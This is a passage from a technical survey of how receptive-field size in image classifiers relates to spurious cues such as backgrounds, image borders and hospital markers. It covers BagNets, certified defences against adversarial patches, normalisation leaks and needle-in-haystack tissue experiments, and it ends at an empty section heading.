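Karjauv covered parts of ImageNet photographs to measure how far information spreads within a network. In Swin and MaxViT, two classifiers that use attention, the correct class ranked first in at least one background position in about 90% of images. That fell to 36% and 38% when the object was covered, so much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the figure fell from between 35% and 55% to between 25% and 35%. Information travels between distant positions in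 both kinds of network, but much more with attention.

This test traces information from the object to the background. The same layers can also carry information from the background to the object, but how much that matters is less clear. When Karjauv covered the background instead, accuracy at the object's positions changed by less than two percentage points in all five networks. In ordinary photographs, the features at the object seem to depend little on the background.

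Unusual backgrounds may cause errors in a different way. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto scenes that fit them less and less, most of the additional errors in ViT-B/16 occurred when few patches anywhere indicated the object's class. The network had lost the evidence before the final step, or had never formed it. We would expect this if the background interferes with the object's features, but the test does not establish the cause.

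A narrow receptive field prevents this mixing at positions well inside the object. Removing background positions from the final feature map can leave background information that was already mixed into the remaining features.

### Position and the edge of the image

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed how the edge of an image lets a convolutional network detect position. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose only non-zero weight is in its bottom-right corner responds to a bright pixel when the kernel's centre is one step up and to the left of that pixel. If the pixel is in the top-left corner of the image, that centre would lie outside the image, where the network computes no output, so the pixel produces no response in the feature map. The kernel does respond to a pixel in the bottom-right corner, and global max pooling preserves this difference. In practice,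 a network with a single 5×5 kernel perfectly distinguished identical patches placed in the two corners.

To test whether networks would use position as a shortcut, Kayhan and van Gemert made small black images containing a red and a green block. The label depended only on which block was on the left. In training, however, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They trained a four-layer network with different treatments of the border, then tested it with the same positions and with the positions swapped:

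| Border treatment | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Standard zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With standard zero padding, the network relied almost entirely on position, although left and right would always have given the correct answer. Removing the padding made this shortcut stronger, and adding more zeros removed it, so the zeros are not the whole explanation. The shortcut depends on whether every weight in the kernel reaches every pixel. Standard padding is too narrow for that, and the wider padding is just wide enough.

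The receptive field determines how far from the image edge a network can detect position. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in the top-left or bottom-right of a black square, then added a black border of increasing width around the square. BagNet-33, whose features cover 33×33 pixels, could tell the two positions apart only when the photographs were near the edge. A ResNet-18 could still do so with a 128-pixel border. Every pixel in a 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge, so a standard network can detect position anywhere in such an image.

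Removing position information helped most when data were scarce. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, the wider padding raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full training set the two versions did about equally well. This fits the chance-match argument that unnecessary features are riskier when there are few images. Position can be a genuine cue, though, because photographers tend to put the main subject in the centre and skies are usually at the top.

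### How much do networks rely on backgrounds?

The Waterbirds dataset lets testers fully control the background. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted them onto water or land scenes from the Places collection. Setpal and Liu used a version in which bird and background match in every training image, rather than in 95% of them as in the original. Their ResNet-50 scored 98.7% on test images with the usual pairings and 41.7% with the pairings reversed, which is worse than guessing.

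Such an extreme correlation says little about ordinary training data. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, therefore built the ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge from ImageNet photographs, grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut out each object and pasted it onto another background, which came either from an image of the same class (Mixed-Same) or from an image of a randomly chosen class (Mixed-Rand). The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

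$$\text{BG-GAP} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Mixed-Same controls for the errors that cutting and pasting cause. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its BG-GAP, the difference between the last two scores, was 6.0 points. Comparing Mixed-Rand directly with the original images would have given a gap of 19.9 points, much of it due to the editing rather than the background.

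Later networks have smaller gaps, but the training procedure matters as much as the date:

| Networks | Training | BG-GAP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, 2020 | ImageNet images from the nine classes only | 12.6–22.0 |
| Convolutional networks, 2020 | All of ImageNet | 6.0–13.6 |
| BiT (convolutional), 2022 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 4.5–7.0 |
| ViT and Swin (transformers), 2022 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 4.0–4.5 |
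| ConvNeXt (convolutional), 2022 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 2.9–3.6 |
| Image-text encoders, 2026 | Image-text pairs, then a linear classifier on ImageNet-9 | 11.1–12.1 |

The 2020 figures come from Xiao and colleagues, and the 2022 figures from Pinto, Torr and Dokania's *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with many more classes. The last row follows from results in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which compares encoders made by training the same transformer in three ways. These encoders are recent, but their final classifier was trained only on original ImageNet-9 images, in which the object and background usually match. Xiao and colleagues had seen larger gaps in networks trained on only the nine classes. They tested whether coarser labels or fewer images were responsible and found no support for either explanation. The lowest gap reported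 in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) is 2.4 points, for a transformer designed to mask out the background.

Large failures can occur even when the average gap is small. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background would make a standard model answer with the background's class. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the label, and using it usually helps a network until the setting changes.

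In a November 2026 paper, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 scenes and ranked each pairing by how similar the object's class was to the scene's original class. Accuracy fell in all 35 models as similarity decreased, by an average of 14.5 points between the most and least similar pairings. Adjusting for size, placement and the difficulty of individual objects and scenes reduced the drop to 9.9 points. The similarity measure came from the weights of trained classifiers, so it may not match human judgement, and measures based on word meanings gave different curves.

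In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) found that a few combinations of object and background cause most of the loss in accuracy. Compared with a plain grey background, a building lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Li used 20 classifiers to find the most harmful assignment of eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of that difference. Such cases are easy to miss in a benchmark that averages over many classes.

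All these tests use edited pictures. For evidence from real changes of scene, Bersch and colleagues cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), which used wildlife camera photographs. Classifiers that recognised animals well at familiar camera locations did much worse at new ones. This test is more realistic, but it cannot isolate the effect of the background because a new location also changes the lighting and camera angle.

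### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Radiographers place small metal markers beside the patient, and these differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that networks can base a diagnosis on these markers instead of on signs of disease (cited in Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*).

A marker that identifies the hospital helps predict disease when hospitals have different disease rates. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 from the first but only 10 from the second show pneumonia. A classifier that identifies only the hospital would rank a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia 78% of the time, counting ties as half. It would appear moderately good at detecting pneumonia without using the lungs, but would do no better than chance on images from either hospital alone.

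A small marker lacks the background's advantage in area. If it fills one position in a 7×7 feature map, that position has only 2% of the weight in the mean, so the response there must be very strong to affect the result. But when receptive fields are wide, features at many other positions can respond to the marker too. Receptive field size may therefore matter more for a small, distant marker than for a background that already fills most of the image.

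### Are transformers more exposed than convolutional networks?

With their view of the whole image, vision transformers might pick up more background cues. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on Waterbirds with three sizes of transformer and three convolutional networks. The worst-group accuracies depended heavily on pre-training:

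| Pre-training data | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 41.8–46.7% | 60.3–64.9% |
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million images | 71.7–89.3% | 75.1–80.5% |

With the smaller pre-training dataset, every transformer did worse than every convolutional network. With the larger one, the two bigger transformers did better than all the convolutional networks, but the smallest still did worse. The same base-sized architecture went from 44.6% to 89.3%, although its two versions also differed in how the training images were altered during pre-training. A comparison that mixes pre-training datasets can therefore favour either design.

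Newer convolutional networks remove most of the transformers' advantage. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% with a large ConvNeXt pre-trained on a similarly large ImageNet collection, almost matching the best transformer, and saw no qualitative difference between the two families on four image datasets. Pinto and colleagues gave all their networks the same pre-training data and measured the smallest background gaps in ConvNeXt. When they repeated Shah and colleagues' test, which joins a digit to a photograph, transformers relied on the digit just as convolutional networks did.

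Waterbirds may also exaggerate the benefit of pre-training. ImageNet-21k includes many of its bird species as classes, so a network can learn to recognise the birds before it trains on the skewed data. Izmailov and colleagues took a ConvNeXt that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new final layer on images with balanced groups, and got 94% worst-group accuracy. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 94.3%. They advise against using the dataset as a main measure of feature learning.

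More pre-training does not always help either. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking* reports that transformers pre-trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, had larger background gaps than both standard convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet.

The clearest evidence that transformers rely on shortcuts more than convolutional networks do comes from small datasets. Suhail and Sethi used a white square whose position indicated the class. They found that transformers relied on the square most and convolutional networks least in all four of their datasets. They mention no pre-training. The shortcut also suits transformers because a vision transformer receives the position of each patch as part of its input, while a convolutional network has to infer position from the image border.

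Ghosal and colleagues also tried restricting attention to nearby patches. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank, and at a distance of two patches the network misclassified every image in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention makes transformers more robust. However, they imposed the restriction only at test time, on a network trained with global attention, and they still let the class token attend to every patch. The result shows that such a network fails when it loses information it was trained to use. A network trained with local attention from the start might learn quite different features.

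## How is a receptive field limited, and what does the limit guarantee?

A designer can limit a receptive field before training by using smaller kernels and strides, by restricting attention to nearby patches, or by giving the network one small crop at a time. The network then learns its features with the limit in place, unlike the transformer that Ghosal and colleagues restricted only at test time. The limit exactly bounds how many features an artefact can affect, but not how much those features influence the final decision. Several common layers also let in information from outside the intended receptive field.

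### Building a BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, turned ResNet-50 into a network that classifies small patches separately. The name BagNet refers to older "bag-of-features" classifiers, which counted small visual patterns in an image and ignored how they were arranged. The construction has four steps:

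1. Start from ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks in four stages. Each block contains a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution.
2. Replace most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions and reduce some of the strides. BagNet-33 keeps a 3×3 convolution in the first block of every stage, BagNet-17 in the first three stages, and BagNet-9 in the first two. All three also have one at the start of the network.
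3. At each position of the final grid, apply the same linear layer to the 2,048 feature values there. This gives every patch a score for every class.
4. Average each class's scores over all positions and convert the averages into probabilities.

The receptive field formula explains the numbers in the names:

| 3×3 convolution | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field after it (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
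| Start of the network | 1 | 3 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stage 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Stage 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Stage 4 | 8 | 33 |

The first three stages each halve the width and height of the grid, so neighbouring positions in the final grid correspond to patches 8 pixels apart. In their code release, *bag of local features models*, Brendel and Bethge describe the result as equivalent to splitting the image into patches, although the network processes the whole image in one pass. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they reduce the grid less and so have more positions to compute.

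BagNet-17 ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012. BagNet-33 did so for 87.6%. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) later tested BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel fields on ImageNette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes. They labelled 92.5%, 95.9% and 97.2% of the images correctly, compared with 99.6% for ResNet-50. The gap was much larger with all 1,000 classes, where BagNet-17 got 56.5% right and ResNet-50 76.1%. These scores show that patches too small to contain most objects can still contain a lot of information about the label.

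### The 177 pixels quoted for ResNet-50

Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, compared networks with receptive fields of 9, 33 and 177 pixels, and described the widest one as a regular ResNet-50. The formula gives a much larger field for the standard network:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
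| 7×7 convolution | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3×3 max pooling | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1, three 3×3 convolutions | 4 | 24 | 35 |
| Stage 2, four 3×3 convolutions | 8 | 64 | 99 |
| Stage 3, six 3×3 convolutions | 16 | 192 | 291 |
| Stage 4, three 3×3 convolutions | 32 | 192 | 483 |

This matches the 483 pixels in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. (A common variant applies the stride of stages 2 to 4 in their first 3×3 convolution instead of before it, which gives 427.)

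The 177-pixel network starts like a BagNet, with a 1×1 and a 3×3 convolution at full resolution, instead of the 7×7 convolution and pooling layer that together shrink the grid fourfold in a standard ResNet-50. If all 16 blocks then have 3×3 convolutions and the four stages have strides of 2, 2, 2 and 1, the receptive field grows from 3 pixels to 13, 41, 129 and 177. A stride of 2 in the last stage would give 209. So 177 pixels is the receptive field of a BagNet with all its 3×3 convolutions restored. Such a network has a final stride of 8, compared with 32 in a standard ResNet-50. On a 224-pixel image, each of its final features depends on at most 62% of the area, while each final feature of a standard ResNet-50 can depend on the whole image.

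### Adjustable fields and filter damping

BagNets come in three sizes. In *Receptive-Field-Regularized CNN Variants for Acoustic Scene Classification*, Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2019) controlled the receptive field of a ResNet with a single setting, ρ. The network, CP_ResNet, takes as input spectrograms, which are images of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. It has a few fixed layers followed by 22 adjustable convolutions. The first ρ of these have 3×3 kernels and the rest have 1×1 kernels. The receptive field is 23 pixels across when ρ is 0, 87 when ρ is 5, and 583 when ρ is 21. Pooling layers increase the spacing between positions, so later 3×3 kernels widen the field more. The first two 3×3 kernels add 8 pixels each, the next four add 16 each, and every later one adds 32.

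Koutini and colleagues (2021) also set the receptive field separately for time and frequency by using kernels such as 3×1. This is useful when a misleading cue extends along only one axis.

Shrinking a kernel from 3×3 to 1×1 also removes eight-ninths of its weights, so a comparison of field sizes can also be a comparison of model sizes. Pawlowski and colleagues compensated by giving their narrow-field networks 2.5 times as many filters. Koutini and colleagues changed the field by adding pooling layers, which have no weights. Separately, they reduced the number of weights without changing the field by letting each filter use only some of the channels. Accuracy varied with the size of the field rather than the number of weights.

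A narrow field can also remove useful information about position. The same pattern can mean different things at low and high frequencies, but a convolution with a small field responds to it in the same way at both. Koutini and colleagues restored this information in a variant of CP_ResNet, without enlarging the receptive field, by giving each layer an extra channel that contains the frequency of every position. If image coordinates were added in the same way, a network could again use position as a shortcut, so such a channel makes sense only when position is a core feature.

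Filter damping shrinks the effective receptive field and leaves the architecture unchanged. Koutini and colleagues multiplied every kernel by a fixed grid of factors that decrease away from the centre:

$$c = (1 - m_t d_t)(1 - m_f d_f)$$

Here $d_t$ and $d_f$ are the distances from the kernel's centre in time and frequency, scaled to reach 1 at the edge, and $m_t$ and $m_f$ set the strength of the damping. With both strengths at 0.9, damping multiplies the middle weight of a 3×3 kernel by 1, the weight at the middle of each side by 0.1 and the corner weights by 0.01. (These values are correct only if Koutini and colleagues meant the centre to be the middle weight. Their published formula places it half a step away in a kernel of this size.) After training, the factors can be multiplied into the weights, so damping does not slow the finished network.

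In the earlier example of 20 layers with equal weights, a rough estimate from the path-counting argument of Luo and colleagues is that damping with the factors 0.1, 1 and 0.1 shrinks the central region that supplies about 95% of the influence from 15 pixels to about 7. The theoretical field stays the same. A network can undo the damping during training by making its outer weights ten times larger. Damping therefore discourages the use of distant cues but does not guarantee that the network will ignore them.

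### Windowed attention and cropping

Transformers need a different method because a standard attention layer connects every pair of patches. Windowed attention lets each patch exchange information only with patches in the same window or within a set distance. This limits each layer, but not necessarily the whole network. A 224-pixel-wide image divided into 16-pixel patches is 14 patches wide. If each patch can attend to patches up to two steps away, information can cross the entire image in seven layers, and a common base-sized transformer has 12. Designs such as Swin move the window boundaries between layers so that information can spread. For the limit to be strict, the windows must stay in the same place throughout the network, and no shared token can both collect information from all patches and pass it back to them.

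Cropping is simpler. The network receives one small crop at a time, and a separate step combines the results. Nothing outside a crop can affect the features computed from it, whatever layers the network contains. But cropping takes more computation. Xiang and colleagues timed a method that classifies every possible 25-pixel-wide strip of an image at 388 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 for BagNet-17. Using fewer crops saves time but may split an object between them.

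### How many positions can an artefact reach?

A limited receptive field lets us count how many features an artefact could possibly affect. Take a network with receptive field $r$ and total stride $s$, and consider one axis of the image. Without padding, output position $i$ depends on pixels $si$ to $si + r - 1$. An artefact $p$ pixels wide that starts at pixel $a$ overlaps this range when

$$a - r + 1 \le si \le a + p - 1$$

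This interval contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers, and the artefact affects one output position for each multiple of $s$ among them. The number of affected positions along the axis is therefore at most

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In two dimensions, a square artefact can affect at most $k^2$ positions. For an artefact 20 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, the formula gives:

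| Network | Receptive field | Stride | Bound per axis | Affected positions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 16 of 729 (2%) |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 25 of 676 (4%) |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 7 | 49 of 576 (9%) |
| 177-pixel field with ResNet-50's stride | 177 | 32 | 7 | 49 of 49 (100%) |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 16 | 49 of 49 (100%) |

The fourth row combines the receptive field that Pawlowski and colleagues quote with the stride of a standard ResNet-50. With the stride of 8 calculated above instead, and no padding, the grid has only 36 positions, and an artefact near the middle of the image can still affect all of them.

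The bound is for the worst placement, and an artefact elsewhere can affect fewer patches. In the top left corner, where a hospital tag might be, it overlaps only 9 of BagNet-33's 576 patches. In a standard ResNet-50, the same tag can affect all 49 positions wherever it is.

### Cues that a sum of patch scores cannot use

BagNets have a second guarantee because they only add up patch scores. If two changes to an image are far enough apart that no patch contains parts of both, their combined effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge point out the odd consequence that five unconnected wheels provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary picture of a bicycle.

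This prevents a BagNet from using any cue that exists only in the relation between distant parts. Suppose an image has a marker in each of two opposite corners, each marker is red or blue, and the label depends on whether the colours match. Let $z$ be the final score, positive for "match" and negative for "no match". Since the effects of the two markers add up, the four possible scores must satisfy

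$$z(\text{red, red}) + z(\text{blue, blue}) = z(\text{red, blue}) + z(\text{blue, red})$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no BagNet can solve this task. Adding a hidden layer after the pooling step removes this guarantee, because it could combine "red is present" with "blue is present".

Limiting a network's receptive field removes few of the cues it relies on if it already treats an image largely as a collection of patches. To test how far ordinary networks do this, Brendel and Bethge blanked out patches covering a quarter of an image, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more. VGG-16 also scored 79.4% on images whose parts had been scrambled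 but whose textures had been kept, compared with 90.1% on the originals.

### Defences against adversarial patches

Security researchers use the same bound to protect classifiers from adversarial patches, small regions designed to cause a wrong answer, such as stickers on a stop sign. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, it misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet images they tested. They identified two causes: the patch lay within the receptive fields of most features, and it produced extremely large scores that dominated the average. A narrow field addresses only the first cause, so each defence also changes how the network combines its scores:

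- **Clipped BagNet** squeezes every patch score into the range from −1 to 1. If an attacker controls $k$ scores per class (here counting positions over the whole grid), those scores can favour a wrong class over the correct one by at most $2k$ in total. The answer is therefore safe if the correct class leads by more than $2k$ on the remaining positions.
- **De-randomised smoothing** gives each crop one vote. The answer is safe if the leading class is more than $2k$ votes ahead. For 49 affected positions, that means a lead of more than 98 votes.
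- **PatchGuard** looks for the region with the most evidence for each class, removes it and adds up the rest. The bound determines how large that region must be.

PatchGuard's guarantee works because an attacker gains nothing by raising a wrong class's score. If the attacked region has the most evidence for that class, PatchGuard removes it. If another region has more, PatchGuard removes that one instead, and the total left over is no larger than the class's evidence outside the attacked region. To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues checked every possible patch location. For each one, they assumed that the attacker had erased all the evidence for the correct class there, and that PatchGuard had then removed the strongest remaining region. They certified the image if the correct class still had the highest score in every case.

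| Defence, tested on ImageNet | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed accuracy, 1% patch | Guaranteed accuracy, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54–55% | 32.3% | 19.7% |

These results are from 2020. Xiang and colleagues note that two later defences, BagCert and randomised cropping, also combine small receptive fields with a safer way of adding up scores. On ImageNette, with a patch covering 3% of the image, PatchGuard guaranteed 79.8% accuracy with a 9-pixel field, 83.0% with 17 pixels and 82.1% with 33. The smallest field did worst because it made the classifier less accurate even without an attack.

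The guarantees also cover spurious cues confined to one region of known maximum size, such as a hospital tag, but not cues spread across the background, such as the water around a bird. PatchGuard cannot distinguish a tag from a small lesion, so it removes the lesion if that is the strongest evidence for disease. This hardly matters for ImageNette objects, which usually fill many patches, and removing a 6×6 block of positions lowered BagNet-17's average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. In a needle task, where a very small object decides the label, PatchGuard could remove all the evidence.

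### Strong scores and background votes

Without one of these changes to the scoring, a few affected positions are often enough to change the answer. Suppose an artefact reaches 49 of BagNet-33's positions and the other 527 each favour the correct class by 1 point. The wrong class wins if the 49 positions favour it by more than 10.8 points each. Nothing in a BagNet prevents such scores, and training can produce them without an attacker because it increases the score of any patch that helps to predict the label.

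Capping the scores would limit this, but the cost increases as the field gets narrower. When Xiang and colleagues capped scores at 5 points and set negative ones to zero, accuracy on ImageNette changed as follows:

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with capped scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 73.8% |

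They explain that a network with a narrow receptive field recognises the object in only a few patches, and those patches need large scores to outweigh the rest. So the networks that most tightly limit how many positions an artefact can reach also depend most on a few large scores.

A BagNet still scores every background patch, so it can still learn shortcuts from the background. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs were usually holding up their catch. The fingers fit inside a small patch, so the network does not need to see the fish. In other images the background mattered less, and the forest behind a deer, for example, contributed almost nothing. How much a background patch contributes depends on what the network has learned about it, and the size of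 the receptive field does not change how much training rewards the network for learning it.

A narrow receptive field keeps distant cues out of the features computed at the object, and with a linear average it also rules out cues that require comparing distant parts. But patches that contain a chest drain can still raise the score for "collapsed lung". To limit their influence, the network has to ignore those patches or give them less weight, for example with a learned mask.

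### Layers that carry information past the limit

The receptive field formula accounts for kernels and strides, but some networks also have layers that use information from the whole image. The most common case is instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of a feature map using that channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all positions:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

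where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a lesion produces a value of 3. After normalisation the value is still about 3. Now let an artefact elsewhere in the image set 49 of the 576 positions to 10. The mean rises to 0.85 and the standard deviation to 2.95, so the lesion's value drops to 0.73. No pixel of the artefact lies inside the lesion's nominal receptive field, but it has removed three-quarters of the lesion's signal.

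*Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (Buglakova, Archit and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak in networks that outline cells and nuclei in large 3D microscope images. Such images don't fit in memory, so the network processes them in overlapping blocks called tiles. If the nominal receptive field were a true limit, two overlapping tiles would give identical predictions wherever both contain the full field. The paper tested a 3D U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every point of the image. With instance normalisation, its predicted boundaries differed between tiles by 0.05 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With fixed normalisation values or no normalisation, the predictions matched exactly.

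The leak was hard to see in a map of the effective receptive field, because the map looked the same with and without instance normalisation. Preprocessing the input can also cause a leak. When Buglakova and colleagues rescaled the brightness of each tile separately but kept the network's own normalisation fixed, the predictions still differed by 0.01 to 0.09.

Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks, uses averages over all positions of all images in the batch during training. After training it uses saved values, so each feature again depends only on its own receptive field. The saved values can be a poor match when the batches are small. In one of the microscopy datasets, the score for cell boundaries was 0.75 with averages from the current input and 0.49 with saved ones. Batch renormalisation, which uses running averages in training as well, scored 0.73 and had no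 leak. Layer normalisation also avoids the leak if it rescales the features of each position separately, as standard vision transformers do.

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, used in the popular EfficientNet family, have a similar effect to instance normalisation. Each block averages every channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers, and uses the results to scale the channels at every position. A chest drain elsewhere in the image could therefore strengthen or weaken a channel at the lesion. Global attention passes on more detailed information because each position can draw on specific other positions. Attention used only for the final pooling leaves the features unchanged, but its weights must add up to 1, so a conspicuous artefact can still take weight away from the lesion.

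How much information leaks in practice depends on the trained network. Buglakova and colleagues also tested UNETR, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers. Its attention layers could use the whole tile, but only the central three patches along each axis had a large effect on a prediction. When the convolutional layers used fixed normalisation, the differences between tiles were barely noticeable.

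The leak also matters for research on receptive fields. Pawlowski and colleagues could fit only small batches of large images into memory, so they replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation in their BagNets. As a result, even the features in the network with a 9-pixel receptive field could depend on averages over the whole image.

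## What do tests with tiny objects in large images show?

Much of the case against wide receptive fields in image classification goes back to *Needles in Haystacks*, in which Pawlowski and colleagues trained networks on needle tasks, where a very small object decides the label of a large image. Networks with the narrowest receptive field did worst when the object was a handwritten digit and best when it was cancer in a tissue slide. The researchers took the tissue result as a sign that networks with wider fields pick up more spurious correlations. The result fits that explanation, but the networks had very few lesions to learn from, and nobody checked which features the networks with wider fields used.

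### Needle MNIST and needle CAMELYON

According to Pawlowski and colleagues, ImageNet objects fill at least 1% of the image, while cancer cells can fill as little as one part in 100 million of a tissue slide. The researchers built two datasets to vary this ratio of object size to image size.

The task in Needle MNIST is to decide whether an image contains a 3. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and stay 28 pixels wide as the images get larger. A positive image contains exactly one 3, at a random position among clutter digits from the other nine classes. A negative image has another clutter digit in place of the 3, so a network can't infer the label from the number of digits.

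| Canvas width (pixels) | Object-to-image ratio | Clutter digits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.1% | 2 |
| 128 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 25 |
| 512 | 0.3% | 100 |
| 1,024 | 0.075% | 400 |

Each setting has 11,276 training images, 1,972 validation images and 4,040 test images, half of them positive.

In Needle CAMELYON, a network must decide whether a crop of tissue contains a breast cancer metastasis, a tumour that has spread from the breast. The crops come from CAMELYON, a public collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch medical centres, which Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. The crops are 128, 256 or 512 pixels wide, and the lesion fills 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–50% or 50–100% of the area. Pawlowski and colleagues took up to 50 random crops around each lesion and cut the negative crops from healthy slides.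 They used the hand-drawn lesion outlines only to select crops, so the networks trained on a yes-or-no label for each crop, without the lesion's location.

The networks were BagNet-style, with receptive fields of 9, 33 or 177 pixels. Combining these three receptive fields with four network sizes and four kinds of global pooling gave 48 architectures. Pawlowski and colleagues ran every experiment with six random seeds.

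### Opposite results on digits and tissue

On digits, the 33- and 177-pixel fields clearly beat the 9-pixel field. A 33-pixel field covers the whole digit, while a 9-pixel field covers about a tenth of its area, so a feature can register a curve or a stroke but not a whole 3. Pooling then records that a curve is present somewhere, without linking it to the other curves of the same digit. The 100 clutter digits will almost certainly include a 2 with a similar upper curve and a 5 with a similar lower one, so images with and without a 3 produce similar pooled features.

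The networks with 177-pixel receptive fields also did well, even though each of their features could depend on about 12 clutter digits on the largest canvas. However, the clutter has no built-in link to the label, so the digit test can measure the harm from too narrow a field but not the benefit of keeping spurious features out.

The 9-pixel receptive field did best on tissue images. Pawlowski and colleagues inferred that most of the useful information is in the texture, and that wider fields pick up more spurious correlations when the network's capacity stays the same.

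Small objects lowered accuracy in both datasets, whatever the size of the receptive field. With the best settings, the networks classified new images reasonably well when the object-to-image ratio was above about 0.3% for digits and 1% for tissue. Below that, accuracy was poor or no better than chance. Pawlowski and colleagues trained networks on 1,400 to 22,552 digit images and found that extra images helped most with the smallest digits. The number of images needed to reach 70% or 85% validation accuracy rose rapidly as the ratio fell. Networks with more filters also did better on small digits, but not when they had only about 3,000 training images.

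### How much tissue do nine pixels cover?

At full resolution, a CAMELYON pixel is 0.23 to 0.25 micrometres wide. Pawlowski and colleagues used downsampling level 3, which shrinks each side eightfold and makes a pixel about 2 micrometres wide. (The documentation of *PatchCamelyon*, a dataset of small patches from CAMELYON slides, gives 1 micrometre per pixel for level 2, which agrees with this.)

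We can roughly estimate the size of a cell from the threshold between the two smallest categories of metastasis, which Litjens and colleagues give as a width of 0.2 millimetres or a count of 200 cells. If 200 cells exactly fill a disc of that width, each is about 14 micrometres across.

| Receptive field (pixels) | Width in tissue (micrometres) | Width in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17–18 | about 1 |
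| 33 | 61–66 | 4–5 |
| 177 | 326–354 | 23–25 |

The best-performing receptive field covers about one cell, which is seven pixels wide at this resolution. A feature of that size can capture colour, coarse texture and perhaps nucleus size, but not how neighbouring cells are arranged.

The lesions can be nearly as small. In a 128-pixel crop, a round lesion that fills 0.1–1% of the area is 9 to 29 micrometres wide, or one to two cells. In a 512-pixel crop, a lesion that fills the same share is three to eight cells wide. The widest receptive field, at 177 pixels, is wider than the whole 128-pixel crop but covers at most 12% of the area of a 512-pixel one.

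### Did the wider fields learn spurious correlations?

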